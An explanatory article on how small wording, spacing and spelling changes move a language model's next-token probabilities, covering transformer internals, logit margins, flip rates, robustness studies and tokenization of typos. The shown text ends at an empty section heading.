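# Why small changes to a prompt can sharply change a language model's output probabilities

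## What happens between the text and the probabilities?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and gives a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Chatbots write their answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one unit each time. The probabilities depend on the exact wording of the prompt, sometimes on details that a human reader would hardly notice. Swapping a word, dropping a letter or adding a line break may make a likely continuation unlikely. Researchers call a small change like this a perturbation, and they use the same word for direct changes to the numbers inside the network.

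A model's answer can change because of either a small or a large change inside the network. If two continuations were almost equally likely, a tiny internal difference is enough to change which one is more likely. But the numbers inside the network must have changed a lot if a continuation had nearly all the probability and then lost it. Following a single prompt through the whole computation helps show why.

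"Fridge" is a sensible continuation of "She put the milk in the". If "cake" replaces "milk", "oven" is at least as good a continuation as "fridge".

### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The list of possible tokens is fixed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its size as 201,088 for both models.

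If each of the six words in the example is one token, the network receives the two prompts as lists of six code numbers that differ only in the fourth place. Each code number only identifies a row of a large table, the embedding table. That row is a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b). The network computes with these vectors and does not use the letters. Replacing "milk" with "cake" swaps one row for another, and training determines how far apart the two rows are.

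At this stage five of the six vectors are exactly the same in both prompts.

### Through the layers

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer computes two things, an attention output and an MLP output, and adds both to the vector that came in:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

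The short formula hides the order of events. In the fuller version that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, attention comes first and the MLP works on the result. With the normalisation step that modern models put in front of each block, this becomes:

a(l) = attention(norm(h(l)), at this position and all earlier ones)

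m(l) = MLP(norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Normalisation brings a vector to a standard length before a block uses it. The usual kind is RMSNorm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives it as norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖, where d is the number of entries in the vector and ‖h‖ is its length. This formula omits a learned scale factor, since one can fold it into the next matrix. The step preserves the vector's direction but discards its original length.

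Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel, 64 in gpt-oss-120b. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, while a mask excludes later positions. Each comparison gives a score, the dot product of the query and key divided by the square root of the head's dimension, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by a final matrix and adds the output to the residual stream.

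Because of that mask, the vectors for "She", "put" and "the", which come before the changed word, are the same in both runs at every layer, apart from possible rounding error. The vectors at the fourth position, where the word changes, differ from the start. Those at the last two positions, "in" and "the", start out the same and differ only after an attention head has copied information forward from the fourth. The network computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so "cake" can affect the prediction only through attention. A head at the final "the" may copy information directly from "cake", or it may copy it from "in" after an earlier layer has moved it there.

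The MLP works on each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. In Ferrando and colleagues' description, each number in the longer list, called a neuron, responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its own fixed vector it adds to the stream. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token.

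Changing a word in the prompt doesn't change the network's parameters, which are the numbers in the embedding table and all the matrices. Training sets these numbers, 116.8 billion of them in gpt-oss-120b, and they don't change afterward. The "milk" and "cake" runs differ in their activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. Despite their name, "attention weights" are activations too, because a head computes them anew for each prompt. In a model with a router, the two words may also use different experts, since only about 5.1 billion of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are used for any one token. Both runs still evaluate the same mathematical function, but on different inputs.

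Sun and colleagues note that most major models have kept this basic design. Some very large recent models depart from the plain sum. DeepSeek (2026) gives its V4 models several parallel residual streams, updated by X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)). A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C spreads the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. With a single stream and A, B and C all set to 1, this reduces to the ordinary sum. In Kimi K3, according to *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on what those outputs contain.

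### From the last vector to the probabilities

After the final layer, the network normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · norm(h)

The resulting numbers are the logits, one raw score per token. They can be negative and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

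p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the vocabulary had only three words in it. With invented logits, the two prompts might come out like this:

| Next token | Logit after "milk" | Probability | Logit after "cake" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 6 | 86.7% | 4 | 26.5% |
| bowl | 4 | 11.7% | 1 | 1.3% |
| oven | 2 | 1.6% | 5 | 72.1% |

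The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them, because the ratio of two probabilities is p(i)/p(j) = exp(z(i) − z(j)). In the "milk" run, the logit for "fridge" is 4 higher than the logit for "oven", which makes "fridge" about 55 times as likely. In the "cake" run, the logit for "fridge" is 1 lower, so "oven" is 2.7 times as likely. An answer's margin is its logit lead over the next most likely answer, and it determines how much the logit differences can shift before another answer becomes more likely.

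Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also split each token's logit into parts. Ferrando and colleagues show that each attention head and each MLP contributes directly to the logit, if the final normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling. The lead of "fridge" over "oven" fell from +4 to −1 between the two runs, and in a real model a researcher could work out how much of that fall each component contributed directly. This would not explain why a component's output changed, since its input came from the components before it.

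The network only computes the probabilities. To produce text, a separate routine picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

### What "it predicts the next token" describes

People often sum up the whole process by saying that the model predicts the next token. As a description of the output's form this is correct. It is also correct about pre-training, the first stage of training, in which an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the loss

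L = −Σ log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1))

where x(i) is the token that really came at position i. If the training text went on with "fridge" after the "milk" prompt, the probabilities in the table would give a loss of 0.14 at that position. Had it gone on with "oven", the loss would have been 4.1, and the adjustment correspondingly stronger.

The word "predicts" fits a finished chatbot less well. OpenAI followed the pre-training of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* explains that this training scores a complete response, and that the model's output, though still produced one token at a time, is no longer a forecast of how an existing text continues. A probability of 72% for "oven" is then the rate at which the program would produce that word under plain random sampling, which may differ from how often people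 would write it.

The phrase "next-token predictor" also leaves open which computation the parameters carry out, and the effects of small changes depend on that computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discuss a transformer with no layers, which computes the logits directly from the embedding of the current token. The best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Both example prompts end in "the", so this model would give them identical probabilities, whatever word replaced "milk". It predicts the next token just as gpt-oss does, so being a next-token predictor does not by itself make a model sensitive to a change in an earlier word.

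*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the wider mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some capacity because it can also be accurately described in less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings. The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them think only about reproduction.

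Experiments on real models show that a network can compute its predictions in ways that would be hard to guess from the training objective. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, where a line break is one of the possible next tokens. They found that the network adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep a running count of characters, which it represents as a position along a curve in activation space. Attention heads then transform these curves.

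Sources disagree somewhat about how far ahead such computations reach. The loss at each position concerns exactly one token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) derives from this a "minimal computation hypothesis" that a model works out what the next token requires and is under no direct pressure to work out more. If the answer to a sum is 578 and the tokenizer splits it into single digits, only the 5 should be detectable inside the network when it is about to write the first digit. If 578 is one token, all three digits should be detectable. The forum post on next-token prediction instead emphasises that training also shapes the work done at a given token to suit the many tokens that follow, because later positions draw on the vectors at earlier ones through attention.

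Rhyming verse gives evidence for the second effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and found internal signs of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Altering those signs changed the word that ended the second line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and say their method may have missed some. The result shows that a token's influence can reach well past the next token, so a change at a line break may first become visible several words later. This does not refute the minimal computation hypothesis, which concerns what training directly rewards, not what a model can represent.

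### What counts as a small change

One can measure the size of a change to a prompt by counting the characters or tokens that differ, taking the distance between the vectors the network computes for the two prompts, or judging how much the meaning has changed. A change is often small by one of these measures and large by another.

In the example, changing "milk" to "silk" replaces one letter and gives the word an entirely different meaning, while changing "put" to "placed" alters far more letters but hardly affects the meaning. A small edit can also change the number of tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that GPT-3 represents "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Changing "940" to "941" therefore moves every later token one position along.

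Changing only the order of words can change a phrase's meaning. "A law book" names a kind of book, while "a book law" names, if anything, a kind of law. Older language software that represented a phrase by averaging its word vectors could not distinguish the two, because the same words give the same average. A transformer can tell them apart because it also takes word position into account.

A distance between vectors has to be reported with where in the network it was measured, and even then the direction of the difference can matter more than its length. Doubling the final vector h would move it by its own full length, but norm(2h) equals norm(h), so no logit would change. A much shorter move can noticeably change the logits if it lies along the direction that separates the "fridge" row of W from the "oven" row.

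A large shift in the output is sometimes correct. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and then the same sentence with Oakland. The right answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, so a model whose output stayed the same would be wrong. Large shifts are puzzling when the change to the prompt doesn't alter its meaning.

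### Terms for what goes on inside

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, have a vocabulary of their own for activations.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept or property. If two features with directions W(1) and W(2) are active with strengths x(1) and x(2), the activation vector contains the sum x(1)W(1) + x(2)W(2). Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for Texas and for being about to name a capital city. The term is not firmly defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any.

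Superposition means that a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to pack five features into two dimensions, which worked when each feature was rarely active. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were unsure whether their results carry over to large models, but Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, take it as an empirical principle that language models represent more things than they have dimensions.

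A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular function. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest circuit responsible for a behaviour. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time.

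Activation patching tests such an explanation. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, records some of its activations, and inserts them while the network is processing another prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to copying and pasting mental states. For example, one could run the "cake" prompt and, at layer 10, replace the vector at the fourth position with the one from the "milk" run. If "fridge" again became the most probable next word, the later positions must still have been using that vector after layer 10. If the output didn't change, they might already have copied the information they needed. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method on features. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

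An attribution graph is a map of influences for a single prompt. Its nodes include features, input tokens and possible outputs, and its edges represent "direct linear causal relationships between features" (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025). To draw one, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features, and then traced which features influenced which others. The path through Texas first appeared in the graph for the Dallas prompt. Because a graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

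## How far do the probabilities move, and when does the answer change?

When two continuations hold nearly all the probability, the margin m, the first one's logit minus the second's, fixes how they divide it. The first one's share is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

This is the softmax with two entries. A margin of 0 gives the first token a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives it 88%, and a margin of 5 gives it 99.3%. A negative margin means the second token is more likely.

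Suppose a changed word lowers the margin by 2. If the margin was 0.2, the first token drops from 55% to 14%. If the margin was 8, the token drops only from 99.97% to 99.8%, which a reader of the output wouldn't notice. Going from 99% to 1% requires the margin to fall by about 9.2, from 4.6 to −4.6.

The slope of the curve accounts for the difference:

dp/dm = p(1 − p)

The probability is most sensitive to the margin at p = 0.5, where a change of 0.1 in the margin moves it by about 2.5 percentage points. At 99%, the slope is about 25 times smaller. With a full vocabulary, the same formula, p(1 − p), gives the slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit. Raising the logit of a rival token j lowers p(i) at the rate p(i)p(j), so if the rival starts with almost no probability, its logit must rise a lot before the leading token's probability falls noticeably.

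Many systems also divide every logit by a temperature setting T before the softmax, so the two-token share becomes 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)). At T = 0.5, the fall in the margin from 0.2 to −1.8 takes the first token from 60% to 2.7%. At T = 2, the same fall takes it only from 52% to 29%. Temperature never changes which token leads. As T approaches zero, though, the program always picks the leading token, which is called greedy decoding. A margin that slips from 0.01 to −0.01 then changes the text, although the model's probabilities have hardly moved.

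### Near ties and reversals

The fall in margin from 0.2 to −1.8 is a near-tie flip, and the fall from 4.6 to −4.6 is a reversal. Each adds one to a count of changed answers.

Compressing a model helps to separate them, because it leaves the prompt alone and shifts the logits slightly. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared a model called Clef-flash with copies that store its parameters in 8 or 4 bits. On 16.3% of the questions the original gave its top answer less than 70%, and those questions held between 86% and 100% of the flips, depending on the copy. Confident answers changed too, but rarely. One 4-bit copy flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original gave its answer at least 90%. (Flips that come purely from how a server groups its requests were all near ties in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).)

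Changes to the prompt show a similar pattern. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to the prompts of models that take both images and text. The new margin was roughly a·m + b, where m is the original margin and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The added text therefore pushed answers in a consistent direction, and a "yes" stayed a "yes" only if its original margin was above −b/a. For example, with invented values of a = 0.8 and b = −0.6, a "yes" with a margin of 0.5 would become a "no", while one with a margin of 3 would not change. Answers flipped most often where the original margin was small. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that the original margin also predicts which answers a rewording will break.

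### Measuring a shift

The change in margin is the most direct measure, but it covers only two tokens. To compare a whole distribution p with a later one q, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on the direction of comparison. For the invented "milk" and "cake" probabilities given earlier, it is 1.22 from "milk" to "cake" and 2.41 the other way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (p + q)/2:

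JS = ½ KL(p‖M) + ½ KL(q‖M)

Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, and is 0.33 in the example. Total variation, ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|, measures how much probability moved from some tokens to others, and is 0.71 in the example. The flip rate is the share of predictions in which the most probable token changed.

These measures can rank the same shifts very differently:

| Margin | First token's share | Total variation | KL | Flip? |
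|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → −0.02 | 50.5% → 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | yes |
| 0.2 → −1.8 | 55% → 14% | 0.41 | 0.45 | yes |
| 8 → 6 | 99.97% → 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.0015 | no |
| 4.6 → −4.6 | 99% → 1% | 0.98 | 4.5 | yes |

The smallest near-tie flip and the full reversal each count as one flip, though their KL divergences differ by a factor of more than 20,000. A large shift in probability can also leave the answer unchanged. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) examined how attributes such as being a caregiver moved models' choices in a medical allocation task. Of all the combinations of model and attribute, the caregiver attribute moved DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities the most, yet the flip rate was only 0.19. In some cases the probability started so far below 50% that even a large increase left it below 50%.

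Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals on the same text. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, and grew roughly as the square root of KL. If every logit moves by an amount proportional to a small ε, the margin also moves in proportion to ε, but KL grows as ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Halving a small perturbation therefore roughly halves the flips and cuts KL to a quarter.

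Felicio also derives an approximation for small shifts that are as likely to raise a margin as to lower it:

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the margin change)

The density term measures how common near ties are. A model with many near ties will often change its answers even under a mild perturbation. But Felicio altered the models, not the prompts. New wording may shift many margins in the same direction, as the irrelevant text did, and then the factor of ½ would not hold.

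### What happens when researchers change the wording

Most behavioural studies record whether an answer was right and ignore the probabilities behind it. In a much-cited 2023 study, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the separators, letter case and spacing in prompts. The largest gap they found between formats with the same meaning was 76 accuracy points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). They tested open models with prompts that contained a few worked examples (*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

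Newer models lose less, though they still lose something. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with open ones. They made four kinds of change: word-level edits such as typos and extra spaces, padding with quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by another model. For each kind they took the worst variant and averaged the accuracy it cost over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The losses for four of the models, in percentage points, were:

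| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt all four of these models, but paraphrasing, which can replace most of the words, did almost no harm to three of them. Romanou and colleagues caution that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language.

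They also split the variance in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance lies entirely between questions if the model always gets half of them right and always gets the other half wrong, and entirely within questions if it gets every question right under half of its wordings. The within-question part was roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because each prompt ran only once and the shares therefore include random variation between runs. A quarter of the total may also be a small amount, since the total variance is only 0.0475 at 95% accuracy.

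Milder, more natural mistakes have smaller effects. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added keyboard typos, altering 5% to 10% of the words in the stronger version. Accuracy fell by between 0.63 and 1.79 points in six models, and the average log-probability of the right answer fell in all six.

Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through about twenty rewordings for eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

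The 38.2% figure is less alarming than it looks, because if each rewording had an independent 5% chance of breaking a right answer, only 36% of right answers would survive twenty rewordings. The rates for single kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Pooled over all models and benchmarks, adding whitespace broke 11.7% of right answers, and turning a problem into a string of smaller questions broke 48.9%. Some of the failures on smaller questions may be due to flawed rewording. Thakur and colleagues print an example in which the visible part of the new version contains only questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. A language model checked that each version kept its answer, but no human did.

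Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, look much steadier in at least one test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. With error rates of 1.2% and 1.4% on two prompts, at most 2.6% of the questions can have switched between right and wrong. The scores of a model with 7 billion parameters were about as steady, at 56.6% to 57.9%, but with accuracy that low, many more answers could have switched in both directions and canceled out.

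Ku changed the instructions and left the questions intact, whereas Romanou and colleagues damaged the questions and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so comparing their results doesn't show whether reasoning made the difference. Reasoning may help only modestly, since the average loss from word-level edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step.

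### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, a program compares the probabilities of the options, such as the letters A to D, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer without having the model write anything. Under some templates, the model would normally begin with a phrase such as "The answer is". The letters then have little probability between them, and the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would have gone on to write.

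To test this, Hua and colleagues put questions to seven models in twelve templates each. They compared this kind of scoring with a judge, a second language model that checks whether the written answer matches the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed closely.

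This is good evidence that log-likelihood scoring can greatly exaggerate how often a template causes a model to get a question wrong, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of the questions. They took this to show that templates have minimal impact, but for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Correctness changed at least once for 14% of the science questions, where Gemma 2 had a tiny standard deviation. Thakur and colleagues also used a judge and still found many flips.

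Judges also add some noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions changed which of two responses it usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. A judge may give different verdicts even on an identical prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. Checking an answer against a known solution is probably easier than choosing the better of two responses, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a different judge.

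Random sampling adds another source of error. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in output to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt. Researchers who run each prompt only once can mistake this variation for an effect of wording. Reading the next-token probabilities directly avoids the problem.

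The template did change how likely each letter was to come next, so the swings under log-likelihood scoring reflect real changes in probability. The mistake was to treat them as changes in which answer the model would give.

### How one early token redirects a long answer

A single next-token prediction is only one step in most answers. Since each chosen token joins the input for the steps after it, the probability of a final answer is a sum over the possible tokens w at any earlier step:

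P(answer) = Σ p(w) · P(answer | w)

Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, one leading to the right answer 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If the openings have probabilities of 55% and 45%, respectively, the right answer has a probability of 54.5%. If a prompt change lowers the margin between the openings by 2, as in the earlier example, that probability drops to 17.8%. By the end of either solution, the model may give nearly 100% probability to the answer that solution reached. Someone comparing only the last tokens would see a complete reversal, although the prompt change only shifted the probabilities of two almost equally likely openings.

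This could explain an apparent exception to the rule that flips mostly happen at near ties. Thakur and colleagues grouped right answers by the average probability of their tokens. In the most confident group, with an average of at least 95%, a rewording made 18.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 38.1% in the least confident group. But an average over a whole answer can hide a near tie. In an answer of 200 tokens, 199 at 99% and one at 55% still average 98.8%. So the result doesn't show whether the rewording reversed a confident prediction or flipped an early near tie.

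In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such points, which they call forking tokens, in GPT-3.5's answers. At each position in an answer, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers. One question was to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the model wrote out an equation that comes to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, a margin of only 0.62 in log probability. It wrote 9.8 and kept that answer.

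Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was another token. A statistical test for forks found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a letter-joining puzzle, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, and none of the answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

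Small chances of a different outcome also add up over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, the chance that none of them does is only 13%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that an answer sampled token by token had, on average, a 13% to 33% chance of avoiding every token that would have greatly shifted the outcome, depending on the task. They changed the generated text, not the prompt, so they did not measure how often rewording a prompt causes such a shift.

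Testing every alternative takes about a million tokens for one answer, so later researchers have looked for signs that take less computation to find. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is high when the probability is spread over several tokens. They measured it at more than a million positions in the chains of thought that Qwen3-8B wrote for competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 at half the positions, equivalent to a two-token split of about 99.9% to 0.1%. It was above 0.672 at the top fifth, equivalent to a split of about 60% to 40%. So even a long chain of thought consists mostly of near-certain tokens, with near ties scattered among them.

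The tokens with the highest entropy were often connecting words like "wait", "however" and "since", or words that introduce an assumption, like "suppose". Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy more than lowering it only at the other positions. Raising it at the other positions could turn the output into nonsense.

High entropy is still an unreliable sign of a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability without changing the reasoning. It proposes testing for a fork by swapping the token and continuing the text, as Bigelow and colleagues did. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had any role in planning the solution. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) located forks by a different method and mostly found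 short mathematical symbols such as "=", "−" and single digits. On one set of competition problems, 83% of the forks came during or right after a key step, where a different sign or digit can change the rest of the calculation.

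## What does a changed letter or space do to the tokens?

The tokenizer turns an edited prompt into a new list of tokens before the model computes any probabilities. The network may receive "youneg", which a reader would recognize as "young" with a stray letter, as two tokens that have nothing to do with "young".

### How a typo breaks up a word

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes. A training program splits a large body of text into bytes, which in ordinary English text are single characters. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

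Suppose a tokenizer had learned these six merges, invented for illustration:

1. y + o → yo
2. n + g → ng
3. yo + u → you
4. n + e → ne
5. ne + g → neg
6. you + ng → young

The word "young" becomes a single token through merges 1, 2, 3 and 6. In "youneg", the "e" separates "n" from "g", so merge 2 no longer applies. Merge 6 doesn't apply either, because it needs "ng". Merges 4 and 5 apply instead and leave the tokens "you" and "neg". The network then looks up the vectors for a pronoun and a word fragment rather than the vector for "young".

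How a tokenizer splits a typo depends on the text it was trained on. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tokenizer trained on web pages may well have a token for "teh", because people so often mistype "the" that way.

Spaces also affect the tokens, because most tokenizers never merge characters across a space. A wrong letter therefore changes the tokens of only one word, but when a space is missing, letters from two words can merge into one token. When the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") is in the wrong place, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, so adding a space or a line break can replace a token without changing any letters.

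### How far character noise moves the output

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested 18 decoder-only models, the kind described so far, from nine families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 1,000 English sentences and either replaced characters with random ones or deleted words, at the same given rate. To compare the effects of the two changes, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions before and after each one.

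They also measured the token-edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old token list into the new one. Character noise caused 4 to 10 times as much distance as word deletion at the same rate. With GPT-2's tokenizer and a rate of 10%, the distance was 0.71 of the original length for character noise and 0.11 for word deletion.

However, the same error rate affects more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas deleting words at a 10% rate removes only 10% of them. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7, so a wrong character changed less than four times as many tokens as a deleted word.

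At 10% character noise, the average divergence ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For comparison, the invented change from "milk" to "cake" gave 0.33. Larger models were not steadier by this measure. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the divergence rose from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion.

The models reacted similarly to missing words but less similarly to wrong letters. To measure this, Tao and colleagues took 1 − JS for each model at each noise level and divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. This ratio averaged 2.0% for word deletion and 4.8% for character noise. The gap narrows if each model's divergence is instead scaled by the level at which it flattens out, giving 5.7% for word deletion and 7.0% for character noise. The choice of model explained only 4.6% of the variation between individual results under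 character noise, and 0.7% under word deletion.

They attribute the wider spread to tokenizers, which split a damaged word in different ways. Their best evidence comes from sentence-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector instead of predicting a token. Under character noise, the spread was 14.2% across nine such models but 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose members shared a tokenizer. However, models with the same tokenizer are often related in other ways. In a more direct test, four models received the same further training. At 10% character noise, the model that reads single characters kept 70% of its performance, while the three with ordinary tokenizers kept 49% to 55%. All four handled missing words about equally well.

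Edits that change the same number of tokens can affect the model differently. At equal token-edit distance, a word edit displaced the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. A likely reason is that deleting a word removes its meaning, while misspelling it leaves fragments from which the network can often recover the original.

### Which components respond to typos

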